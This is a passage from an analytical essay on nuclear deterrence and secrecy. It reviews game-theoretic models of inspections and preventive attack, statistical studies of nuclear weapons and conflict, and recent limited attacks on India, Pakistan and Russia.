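There is also an equilibrium with full ambiguity, in which nobody admits inspectors. A crazy small power always invests. A normal one may invest only some of the time, but if it never invested, the big power would realise this and too many opportunists would attack. Ambiguity therefore protects unarmed small powers only if enough others are armed.

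An invented example shows how much the two equilibria can differ. It uses the values above and spreads the variable *a* evenly from −10 to 10, so half of all big powers are doves and half are opportunists. Investing in weapons lowers the small power's payoff by 3.2 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. An attack lowers its payoff by 11, but having weapons restores 10 of that.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
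|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power ends up armed | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 10% | 40% |

Under ambiguity, normal small powers invest only 28 percent of the time, and as a result far fewer of them get weapons. The chance of weapons needed to deter an opportunist with a = 2 rises from 20 percent to 25 percent. It rises because crazy countries now make up a larger share of the armed ones, which makes the big power more willing to attack.

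In this example, doubt lowers the unarmed small power's risk of attack only from 50 to 40 percent, and it exposes the armed one to attackers that the sight of its weapons would have deterred. Overall, ambiguity prevents weapons from spreading but makes an attack four times as likely. It could also reduce attacks if most opportunists had only a little to gain, because a modest amount of doubt would then stop nearly all of them. The name *deterrence by doubt* is therefore slightly misleading, since the model's main result is about the spread of weapons.

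Every type of big power in the example prefers ambiguity, including those that attack, because they are less likely to meet an armed opponent. This depends on how much the small power has to pay for its weapons:

- If they are so expensive that it would not arm even when everyone could see that it was weak, secrecy does nothing to discourage it from arming. Big powers have nothing to lose from inspections, and the conventional case for them is right.
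- If they are very cheap, it will probably arm whether or not it can hide, so opportunists might as well have the information.
- If the cost lies in between, ambiguity can reduce arming enough to benefit every type of big power.

The small power may be worse off even when the big power gains, because opportunists sometimes attack an armed country by mistake. In the example, the small power does about equally well under either arrangement.

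### Asking for inspections

When weapons are cheap enough that some opportunists prefer disclosure, the big power's message can affect what the small power does. In the third equilibrium, called mixed inspections, the big power sends either a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. After a tough message, the small power invests and, if it succeeds, shows its weapons. After a conciliatory message, a normal small power is less likely to invest, and it reveals nothing.

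The most aggressive big powers do not send the tough message. If the investment in the example costs 2.4 instead of 3.2, the big powers with *a* between about 1.7 and 5 demand inspections. Doves and the least tempted opportunists send the conciliatory message because they don't intend to attack. Opportunists with *a* above 5 would also send it, as would a hawk, and then attack a country they had encouraged to stay unarmed.

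The small power knows that a friendly message may come from such a false dove. If there are too many hawks relative to doves, it will arm whatever the big power tells it, and the equilibrium breaks down. Baliga and Sjöström think that hawks are rare where nuclear weapons are involved, because few governments would attack a country they knew had them. That seems right for an invasion but is less clear for a limited attack, since their model assumes that any attack leads to the use of the weapons.

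If only the small power knows how much a weapons programme would cost, it can make a definite decision that still looks uncertain from outside. The government therefore need not leave the programme to chance, which some critics of models like this find implausible. A more serious limitation is that weapons in the model are either absent or ready, and inspectors are infallible. Real programmes take years, and Baliga and Sjöström note that a state may be most vulnerable when it has completed only some of the steps.

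### When intelligence is imperfect

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a target at this more vulnerable stage. They count a bomb that is a year or two from completion as a bomb, and a successful strike destroys it. The attacker wants to strike if the bomb exists and to hold back if it does not, the reverse of what an opportunist wants. A target without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities. But some governments would lose so much standing at home or abroad by opening them that they would rather be attacked.

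The attacker cannot tell which kind of government it faces, and it relies on an intelligence system that reports either a bomb or no bomb. Both sides know how often the report is correct. In the main worked example it is correct 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of targets would never open their facilities. The outcomes have these values:

| | Value to the target | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
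| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

The attacker does better by striking if it thinks the chance of a bomb is more than about 53 percent. The target wants a bomb so badly that, without one, it is only slightly better off left in peace than attacked. Targets that can easily open their facilities do so. The rest build a bomb 82 percent of the time, and the attacker knows this. The attacker always strikes if its intelligence reports a bomb. Reports of no bomb are wrong often enough that the chance of a bomb is still about 53 percent, where striking and holding back are equally good for the attacker, and it strikes after 37.5 percent of them. The overall chance of an attack is 73 percent.

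The formulas that Jelnov and colleagues provide also give the result for better intelligence. If reports are correct 95 percent of the time and everything else stays the same, it looks very different:

| | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target builds a bomb | 74% | 6% |
| Overall chance of attack | 73% | 9% |
| Chance of attack after a correct report of no bomb | 37.5% | 0% |

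Weaker intelligence makes the attacker more aggressive because it makes the target bolder. A target that expects to escape detection is more likely to build, and an attacker that understands this has more reason to strike. With accurate intelligence so few targets build that nearly half of all reports of a bomb are false alarms, and the attacker sometimes holds back even after receiving one. The switch between the two patterns comes at an accuracy of about 86 percent. (The published example gives 82, which does not match the formula printed beside it.)

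The target is also better off when its enemy has good spies. Jelnov and colleagues point out that it might even want to leak information to the spies, which could be less burdensome than opening its facilities. But good intelligence gives the target less reason to open them. In the 95 percent version, even the governments that could easily admit inspectors refuse, because an innocent one can usually rely on the spies to clear it.

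These results depend on the target being desperate for a bomb. If it placed more value on being left in peace without one, the attacker would never strike after a report of no bomb, however poor its intelligence. In the model, the target also cannot influence what the spies report. A government that could fool them would weaken the link between accurate intelligence and restraint.

### Preventive attack on suspected programmes

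A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon does not think a shift in power is enough to explain such an attack, since the rising state could offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But it cannot commit to honouring the deal once it is strong. This inability to commit is his other main explanation for war, and it applies even when neither side has secrets.

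*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) adds that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rival can see every investment, peace prevails because the government knows the rival would attack before the weapons were ready, so it does not start building them. If the investment can go undetected, the government may be tempted to present its rival with a finished arsenal. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

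In this model, secrecy therefore causes war by tempting a state to arm, and a state that has resisted the temptation may be attacked anyway. A preventive war may also only delay arming. Debs and Monteiro's appendix sets out a version of the game that tracks how long the effects of such a war have lasted, so the target can regain the option to arm.

An innocent state could try to save itself by admitting inspectors. But in this model, as Jelnov and colleagues observe, the strong state may have other reasons to attack, such as a wish to control the weak state's resources. Proof that the weak state has no weapons would reassure a strong state that fears them, but it might encourage one that wants to attack for other reasons.

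### Which result applies

The models disagree about what suspicion does. With the invented values used above for Baliga and Sjöström's model, a 20 percent chance that the target has weapons is enough to prevent an attack. In the example that Jelnov and colleagues give, a chance above 53 percent is enough to cause one. Both can be written as a single test. Let u be the chance that there is a weapon or a programme to destroy, and keep q for the chance that the target has weapons it could use in reply. With a, c and d as before, an attack pays if

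a + u × d > q × c

For a finished arsenal that can strike back, u and q are equal, and the test reduces to the opportunist's rule. For an unfinished programme, q is zero, so suspicion can only encourage an attack. For example, an attacker might lose 1 by striking an empty site (a = −1), with c = 12 and d = 2 as before. If it is 60 percent sure that the target has an unfinished programme, the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0, so it attacks. If it is equally sure that the target has a finished weapon, the right-hand side is 7.2, so it does not attack. A state building a bomb therefore has good reason to hide the programme until it is complete, and may then have reason to let others suspect that it has a weapon.

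The effect of secrecy also depends on whether the rival overestimates or underestimates the state's strength. A weak state can deter a rival by bluffing if secrecy keeps the rival from knowing that it is weak, but a strong state gets no deterrence from hiding its strength. Japan in 1904 was stronger than Russia believed, and its secrecy encouraged Russia to refuse a compromise.

The options short of war also matter. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the big power can only attack the small power or leave it alone. Governments in real crises usually make demands first, and one that would not risk a war outright may still demand more than its target will concede, as state A did over the territory worth 100. Doubt about the target's strength can therefore prevent a deliberate invasion but still contribute to a war that begins when negotiations fail.

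## Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and conflict

In the models, nuclear weapons can prevent attacks, provoke them or keep them small. Political scientists compare the conflict records of states with and without the bomb to find out which effect has been most common. They have drawn opposing conclusions from much the same data, largely because they disagree about which states to compare.

### How an incident becomes data

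Most of these studies follow dyads, or pairs of states, from year to year. France and China in 1975 are one observation, called a dyad-year, and France and China in 1976 are another. According to *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, this approach dominates research on war, partly because conflict varies so much between pairs. For each dyad-year the researcher records whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons, how much conflict there was, and other influences on it, such as distance, trade and the balance of conventional forces. The conflict data usually come from the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, which covers everything from threats of force to wars. A war normally means at least 1,000 battle deaths.

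The sinking of the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, shows how this works. It went down in 2010 during a joint exercise with the US Navy, almost certainly because a North Korean submarine attacked it, and 46 of the crew died. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, turned the incident into a number for North Korea and the United States as follows:

1. They took the two states' actions from the dataset, which lists a North Korean use of force and an American show of force. The deaths don't count for this pair, because all the dead were South Korean.
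2. They gave each state 1 point for no military action, 2 for a threat, display or use of force, and 3 for war, with an addition for its own battle deaths. North Korea and the United States got 2 points each.
3. They added the two scores and subtracted 2, which gave the pair a conflict level of 2 for 2010 on a scale from 0 to 6.
4. They averaged the level over five years, so the sinking added 0.4 to the 2010 figure.
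5. They counted both states as nuclear-armed, because they date North Korea's deterrent from its first test in 2006.

Classifying North Korea as a nuclear state at the time of the sinking was a judgement. The US secretary of state had said in 2002 that North Korea had possessed a couple of weapons for years, and North Korea declared itself a nuclear state in 2005, but it did not convincingly show that it could put a warhead on a missile until 2013. A researcher who preferred that date would list the sinking as a dispute between a nuclear United States and a non-nuclear North Korea. North and South Korea also form a separate pair, for which the 46 deaths do count, so the same attack can appear both as a dispute without deaths between two nuclear states and as a deadly dispute in which only the attacker had nuclear weapons.

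Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 show how unevenly the observations are spread:

| Nuclear states in the pair | Number of pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear states appear 25 times as prone to conflict as pairs without nuclear weapons. But most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little reason or opportunity to fight, while states often build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies. The figure for nuclear pairs also depends on very few rivalries. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no disputes, while five (India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Russia, US–Pakistan and Russia–China) account for more than four-fifths of the conflict, and India and Pakistan alone for about a quarter.

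### A factor of 2.7 million

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) used regression to estimate how the chance of conflict between two states changes with their nuclear status, after allowing for other recorded differences between pairs of states. He found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that such states take more risks in smaller disputes. This looked like strong support for the stability-instability paradox.

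Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. No plausible theory of deterrence predicts an effect that large. They reran the analysis with the original data and code and traced the figure to a computational error.

Regressions of this kind are prone to absurdly large estimates when one category contains no wars at all. An invented example shows why. Suppose that nuclear pairs have gone 1,000 dyad-years without a war, and that other pairs fight one war in every 10,000 dyad-years. The software looks for the effect that makes this record most likely:

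| Assumed effect of nuclear weapons on the risk of war | Chance of no war in 1,000 dyad-years |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 148 times lower | 99.93% |
| 22,000 times lower | 99.9995% |
| 2.7 million times lower | 99.999996% |

Each larger effect fits the record slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The software stops when the improvement becomes too small to register, and it may report whatever number it has reached. Yet the record barely counts against the possibility that nuclear weapons have no effect, because even then there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no war.

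In the example, a single war would make nuclear pairs look ten times *more* warlike than the rest. The 1999 Kargil War could have this effect, because its death toll was so close to the threshold of 1,000 that its status as a war depends on the count. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has pointed out that India fought under restrictions because it was worried about Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that these restrictions increased Indian deaths, which may have made the conflict a war for statistical purposes.

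Using methods they consider more suitable, Bell and Miller found that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They also found no significant difference in low-level conflict, once the analysis accounts for how much the two states fought before both had nuclear weapons. This removes the evidence for a huge effect, but a moderate one could easily go undetected in so few dyad-years. Bell and Miller also note that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight one another. Most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway.

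### When only one side has the bomb

Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states than between two non-nuclear ones. Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but no more wars. The extra disputes seemed to come from nuclear states widening their interests and clashing with countries they had not fought before. Bell and Miller did not find that nuclear states picked fights with states they had previously not dared to provoke, as would be expected if nuclear weapons made them feel safe enough to challenge stronger opponents. These findings suggest that a nuclear-armed Iran would be more likely to quarrel with new opponents in the Gulf than to step up its conflict with Israel or Saudi Arabia.

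In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Suh (2023) argues that even this finding depends on two questionable choices. Bell and Miller included every pair of states in the world, and they pooled them in one regression, as though the pairs differed only in the variables measured. Pooling can make a lasting difference between countries look like an effect of the bomb. The United States, for instance, would probably have more disputes than Tanzania if neither had nuclear weapons. When Suh used methods that allow for such differences, the evidence for emboldenment became much weaker. Suh still found a deterrent effect, with other states less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear state.

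Suh's criticism of the pooled comparison is persuasive, and his result is the best statistical evidence that nuclear weapons discourage attacks of some kind. But a militarised dispute may be only a threat or a show of force, so fewer disputes do not necessarily mean fewer invasions. Methods that allow for lasting differences between countries also tend to rely on the few states that acquired nuclear weapons during the period, because a state that had them throughout has no years without them for comparison.

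Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, reached a compatible result by studying all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear states are more restrained in using violence, and that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with nuclear *programmes*, however, had more crises than others. The models of preventive attack would predict this, though another possible explanation is that states start programmes because they already have dangerous neighbours.

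### Fighting through others

Most of these studies cover only direct confrontations between states. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that this explains the mixed results. They added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and, in a large statistical comparison of pairs of states, found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with both researchers, gives proxy wars, help for foreign security forces, covert action and cyber operations as examples of indirect conflict.

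If rivals switch to indirect conflict because direct war has become too dangerous, a fall in direct conflict overstates how much peace nuclear weapons have brought. That is a reasonable interpretation of the Cold War. But the major nuclear powers also have client states and intelligence services around the world, and might have fought through others even without nuclear weapons. To show that they switched, a study would have to find that indirect conflict rose as direct conflict fell within the same rivalries.

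### Nuclear postures

A yes-or-no code for nuclear weapons treats a few unacknowledged bombs in the same way as thousands of warheads on alert. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, calls this an "existential bias" because it assumes that merely having the weapons should be enough to deter. He coded the regional nuclear powers (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) by their posture, meaning what they had prepared their weapons to do:

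- **Catalytic:** the state has a few weapons, often unacknowledged, and hints that it might use them so that a powerful friend will step in. According to MIT News, Narang's examples are Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s.
- **Assured retaliation:** the state prepares to survive a nuclear attack and reply to it. India and China have taken this approach.
- **Asymmetric escalation:** the state threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, against a conventional attack. Pakistan has done this since the 1990s, and France did it during the Cold War.

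Narang found that only an asymmetric escalation posture deters other states from starting and escalating conventional conflicts. Small arsenals had little success, and even assured retaliation did not prevent intense conventional fighting. This is roughly what the attacker's test would predict. A yes-or-no code for nuclear weapons is a crude measure of q, the chance that the target has a usable weapon. Posture also partly reflects s, the chance that the target would use the weapon, which is low for a state that has prepared its weapons only to answer a nuclear attack.

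The catalytic result matters most for hidden capabilities, but it is harder to interpret because Narang's coding cannot separate the possible explanations. An attacker might ignore a catalytic posture because it doubts that the weapons exist, doubts that they would be used, or does not expect a friendly state to intervene.

In a 2015 roundtable on the book that grew out of this research, Andrew Coe called the statistics its "weakest link" (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*). His main worry was that a severe nearby threat affects both the posture a state chooses and its chance of being attacked. A state with a catalytic posture might be attacked often because of its aggressive neighbours rather than its posture. Narang replied that his analysis already included the balance of conventional power, which is closely related to the threat. He added that the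 problem should make his main result stronger, because the states that choose asymmetric escalation tend to be those in most danger, yet they still have less conflict.

This is a good defence of the finding about asymmetric escalation, but it leaves the finding about catalytic postures open to doubt, because if danger can hide part of the benefit of one posture, it could hide all the benefit of another. The positive finding also rests mainly on France and Pakistan, and France spent the Cold War behind a line of NATO allies. In the same roundtable, Montgomery questions whether deterring attacks is the right test of a catalytic posture, since its purpose is to bring in a protector. By that standard, both Israel and Pakistan had some success.

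Asymmetric escalation also makes a state more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake or without authorization, because the state must be ready to use them early. Narang acknowledges this risk and does not recommend the posture to states that can manage without it.

### Two tests of the stability-instability paradox

Snyder's argument is about how secure two nuclear arsenals are, so comparing nuclear with non-nuclear states doesn't really test it. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) therefore looked only at pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons. Their data cover 624 dyad-years from 1950 to 1992, with 46 disputes. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for unstable pairs.

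After allowing for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, Kroenig and Trager estimate that moving from instability to stability raises the chance of a dispute by 952 percent. For an average pair, the estimated yearly chance rises from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. These estimates are imprecise, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from almost zero to 0.4 percent under instability and from almost zero to 3.4 percent under stability.

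The association between stability and more disputes held in each of Kroenig and Trager's checks. They tried a stricter definition, under which a pair of states was unstable if one side held at least three-quarters of the pair's warheads, and a graded index based on the size and variety of both arsenals. They also considered whether dispute-prone states build better arsenals, which would reverse cause and effect, and reran the analysis without the US–Soviet and India–Pakistan rivalries.

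But a state that can reach an enemy's homeland may still lack a second-strike capability, since an attacker might destroy its missiles on the ground. States that can deliver weapons over long distances also tend to have wide interests, and so more to quarrel about. The disputes include mere threats, so the study provides little evidence about whether stability makes conventional *wars* more likely.

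Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison from several real cases, to estimate how nuclear weapons affected conflict between India and Pakistan. Nobody can observe what the two countries would have done after 1990 without nuclear weapons, and no other pair is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The artificial pair is 57 percent Egypt–Israel, 32 percent Greece–Turkey and 11 percent Nicaragua–Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile–Argentina. Bailo and Goldsmith chose these weights to match the level of conflict between India and Pakistan as closely as possible up to 1990, when they judge that Pakistan became a nuclear state. Any later difference between the real and artificial pairs is their estimate of the effect of nuclear weapons.

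They applied the method to three rivalries:

| Pair | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | About the same, close to zero |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Lower |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox in its general form. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version based on Powell's 2015 model, in which conflict should rise when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. That describes both Pakistan and North Korea, but conflict rose only for Pakistan. China and India care relatively little about their disputed border, so Powell's model does not predict an increase there.

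The Korean comparison is weak evidence because it covers only the four years from 2007 to 2010. The Indian and Pakistani result has weaknesses too. More than half of the stand-in is a pair of countries that signed a peace treaty in 1979, so its calm is not surprising. The method also cannot separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effects of anything else that changed between India and Pakistan at about that time, including the insurgency in Kashmir, which began before 1990.

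The conflict scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same fatality score. The India–Pakistan wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people in battle than the Kargil War, yet the five-year average is higher around 1999, when smaller clashes were more frequent. Nuclear weapons may have made fighting between the two countries more common but kept it from growing as large as before, and the scale could detect only the first effect.

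### What rivals believed at the time

Deterrence works through an attacker's beliefs, which the datasets do not record. Gavin (2019), in *Forum 21*, observes that it is nearly impossible to say anything definite about a war that never happened, and that deterrence depends on fear and resolve, which are hard to observe. A year without an attack looks the same in the data whether the rival was deterred or never considered attacking.

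Coding hidden arsenals introduces another error, because researchers use what is known now rather than what was known at the time. Kroenig and Trager count South Africa's weapons from 1979, using information its government released only after disabling them in 1990. For Israel, they use yearly estimates from 1967 onward, based on how much bomb material its facilities could have produced. Estimates of the Israeli arsenal since the mid-1980s range from 70 to 400 weapons. Starting dates also differ between datasets. Narang's data give India an assured retaliation posture from 1974, when it tested a nuclear device, but Bailo and Goldsmith count it as a nuclear state only from 1988, and Montgomery notes that it had no usable weapons until then.

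Such errors can hide a real effect. Suppose a state faces a 10 percent chance of attack each year, which falls to 4 percent if its rivals believe it has the bomb. If rivals believed this in only half of the years that researchers now code as nuclear, the average chance of attack in those years would be 7 percent, and nuclear weapons would seem half as effective as they are.

Statistical studies count a state without nuclear weapons as non-nuclear, even if its rivals suspect it has them and may be treating it as armed. If that suspicion deters the rivals from attacking, the non-nuclear group looks safer than it otherwise would, and the measured benefit of having weapons shrinks. If the suspicion provokes a preventive attack, the non-nuclear group looks more dangerous, and the benefit appears too large. To correct for this, researchers would need to code what each rival's intelligence service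 believed in each year, and for most rivalries those files are still closed.

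## Limited attacks on states with declared arsenals

India, Pakistan and Russia openly say that they have nuclear weapons. A state that attacks one of them knows the weapons exist and has to guess only whether the target would use them in response to that attack. In the attacker's test, q is close to 1 and nearly all the doubt is about s. Attacks on these states therefore show what nuclear weapons fail to deter even when everyone knows about them.

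### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied empty Indian mountain posts near Kargil. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory and overlooked a highway that supplied Indian troops. Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College writes in *Threading the Needle* that Pakistan's plan remains unclear. Its commanders seem to have expected that India would be unable to retake the heights and reluctant to widen the war, and that other countries would step in to end it.

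India set out to retake the posts without crossing the line. At first it used only infantry. On 25 May the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, let the air force join in, but only on India's side. The limits made the fighting harder, and an early assault on the important Tololing Ridge failed. V. P. Malik, the army chief, later called this period "the closest we came to enlarging the conflict area". Indian troops took the ridge in June and Tiger Hill, another key position, on 4 July. Pakistan announced the same day that it would withdraw, after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had flown to Washington to ask for help in ending the war.

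Pakistan's foreign secretary had warned on 31 May that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal. Bruce Riedel, who worked for President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief during the war, denied this and said the weapons were not yet operational. If he was right, India was being careful about weapons that Pakistan could not yet use.

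### The air strikes of 2019

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India responded by bombing what it called a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. This was the first time one nuclear state had used air power on another's soil. India carried out only one raid and said it had avoided military targets.

Pakistan announced a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons (The Week, *A year after Operation Sindoor*, 2026). The next day, its aircraft struck the Indian side of the Line of Control, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It sent him home two days later, and the crisis died down.

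### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites it linked to militant groups. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab, and seven of the nine were close to Indian-administered Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper inside Pakistani Punjab than India had struck since 1971. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, but did not aim at Pakistani forces and called the strikes "non-escalatory".

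Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that day (there is evidence for up to four) and then sent drones against Indian military bases. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes how the range of targets widened from day to day. India attacked radars and then air defences, and Pakistan fired at 36 places on 8 May. By 10 May India was striking air bases. BusinessWorld reported that one of them, Nur Khan, is just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning.

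Neither side sent manned aircraft into the other's airspace, though the Stimson Center attributes this to respect for the other's air defences. Neither side launched a ground offensive, and fewer than 200 people seem to have died. A ceasefire followed on 10 May, after intensive American diplomacy.

Open nuclear signals were fewer than in many earlier crises, and the main one was confused. Pakistan's government announced another meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister said it had not taken place, according to The Truth International's *Top Nuclear Body*. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) argue that most such signals are "noise", meant partly to alarm Washington into restraining India. They find no public evidence that Pakistan took any practical steps towards using a nuclear weapon in the 2001–2025 crises they studied. Yusuf, a former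 Pakistani national security adviser, may want his country to look responsible. But the retired Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, also describes rhetorical noise rather than raised alert levels.

### India's widening attacks

India's attacks have grown since 1999:

| Year | What India attacked | A limit that held |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops on India's side of the Line of Control | No crossing of the line |
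| 2016 | Targets just across the line | No attack outside Kashmir |
| 2019 | One site in undisputed Pakistani territory | No attack on Pakistani forces |
| 2025 | Nine sites, then air defences and air bases | No ground offensive |

Pakistan had tried to prevent this. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning, named four things that could lead to nuclear use: the loss of a large part of its territory, the destruction of much of its army or air force, economic strangulation, and large-scale internal subversion. India then began planning quick, shallow invasions that would stay below these thresholds. The Tribune's *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric* reports that Pakistan responded in 2011 by deploying Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of 60 kilometres. In 2015 Kidwai said the aim was to leave India no room for war below the nuclear level.

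India has struck undisputed Pakistani territory from the air despite Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons early. These strikes count against Narang's finding, published before any of them, that such a threat deters conventional attack. But Pakistan built Nasr to stop a ground invasion, which India has not attempted. The posture may well deter armoured columns but do little to deter cruise missile strikes. Pakistan's leaders seem to have seen this gap, because in August 2025 they announced a new rocket force that, according to The Week, gives them more conventional options.

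### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and faces one of the two largest arsenals in the world. In June 2025 its security services hid short-range drones in cargo trucks, parked them near Russian air bases as far away as the Chinese border, and launched them by remote control over Russia's mobile phone network. Most of the bases housed heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine says the attack, called Operation Spider's Web, destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command and control, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO.

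Russia said in 2024 that any attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Its revised doctrine of that November also allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatens the country's territorial integrity, or on news of a mass launch of missiles and drones across its border. Russia responded to Spider's Web by firing 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv. According to Gottemoeller, it did not renew its open nuclear threats. The raid left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched, so it was far from removing the country's second-strike capability.

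By late 2026 strikes deep inside Russia had become routine. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) found that nearly half of the attacks recorded in November were on the oil and gas industry, and that they affected about 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Industry sources told Reuters that drone attacks had cut the amount of oil refineries processed by 45 percent since late October, in a report The Straits Times published as *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes*. The same report describes the destruction of the road section of Russia's bridge to Crimea. On 26 November Ukraine hit an air base for the fourth time in two weeks, according to Murdoch's *Ukraine's Neptune missiles hit Russian airbase used for glide-bomb attacks* (2026). A week later its drones reached a refining town 1,130 kilometres from the front, according to Zoria's *Locals report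 smoke near a Russian aircraft plant* (2026).

Russia responded with more conventional attacks and with threats. On 23 November Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, wrote that Russia's opponents had already created situations in which it considers a nuclear strike, but that there had been no "direct necessity" for one. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev has little direct power and has often made such threats. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group quoted in tv3.lt's *Medvedevas pagrasino branduoliniu ginklu*, judges that years of Ukrainian strikes and operations on Russian soil have not made Russian nuclear use more likely.

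### The argument that nuclear deterrence is failing

Gottemoeller concludes from these wars that nuclear deterrence is not working against conventional attack. Her argument has five steps:

1. Governments have long assumed that nuclear weapons are the surest guarantee of their security.
2. Opponents have nevertheless attacked Russia, Israel, India and Pakistan with conventional weapons, and some have aimed at nuclear forces or facilities.
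3. The nuclear states did not reply with nuclear weapons, because the taboo on using them is strong. In 2022, when Russian troops were retreating in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin apparently came close. His own generals, China, India and probably the United States dissuaded him.
4. Cheap and accurate drones and missiles are putting such attacks within reach of more states and armed groups.
5. Deterrence by punishment is therefore weakening, and deterrence by denial is becoming more valuable.

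She recommends that nuclear states spend more on protecting their bases and less on new weapons, and that they stop making threats they will not carry out. She thinks an empty threat either weakens deterrence or pressures the government that made it to prove it was serious. She also proposes a pledge not to attack nuclear facilities, and advises states that are considering building a bomb to reconsider.

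Gottemoeller makes two exceptions. The first is the relationship between NATO and Russia. NATO has increased its help to Ukraine in careful steps, and Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory, so fear of nuclear war still restrains both. She suggests this may be because the American and Russian arsenals are so large, or because neither country could disarm the other in a first strike. The second is South Asia, where nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting in 2025 but did alarm outside powers into helping end it.

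The second and third steps are well supported, at least for Russia and South Asia. The claim that deterrence is *weakening* requires a comparison with the past, and the evidence for that is weaker. States without nuclear weapons have long fought states that had them. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The Correlates of War dataset lists sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states without nuclear weapons.

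Weak states can now strike farther and for less money. In the attacker's test, cheap drones raise G, the expected gain after the costs of fighting, because the attacker risks less to do the same damage. More attacks would then go ahead even if nuclear threats were as credible as before. This supports Gottemoeller's case for better defences, which reduce G, but it does not show that anyone takes nuclear threats less seriously than in 1950.

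### Do nuclear weapons still limit the size of wars?

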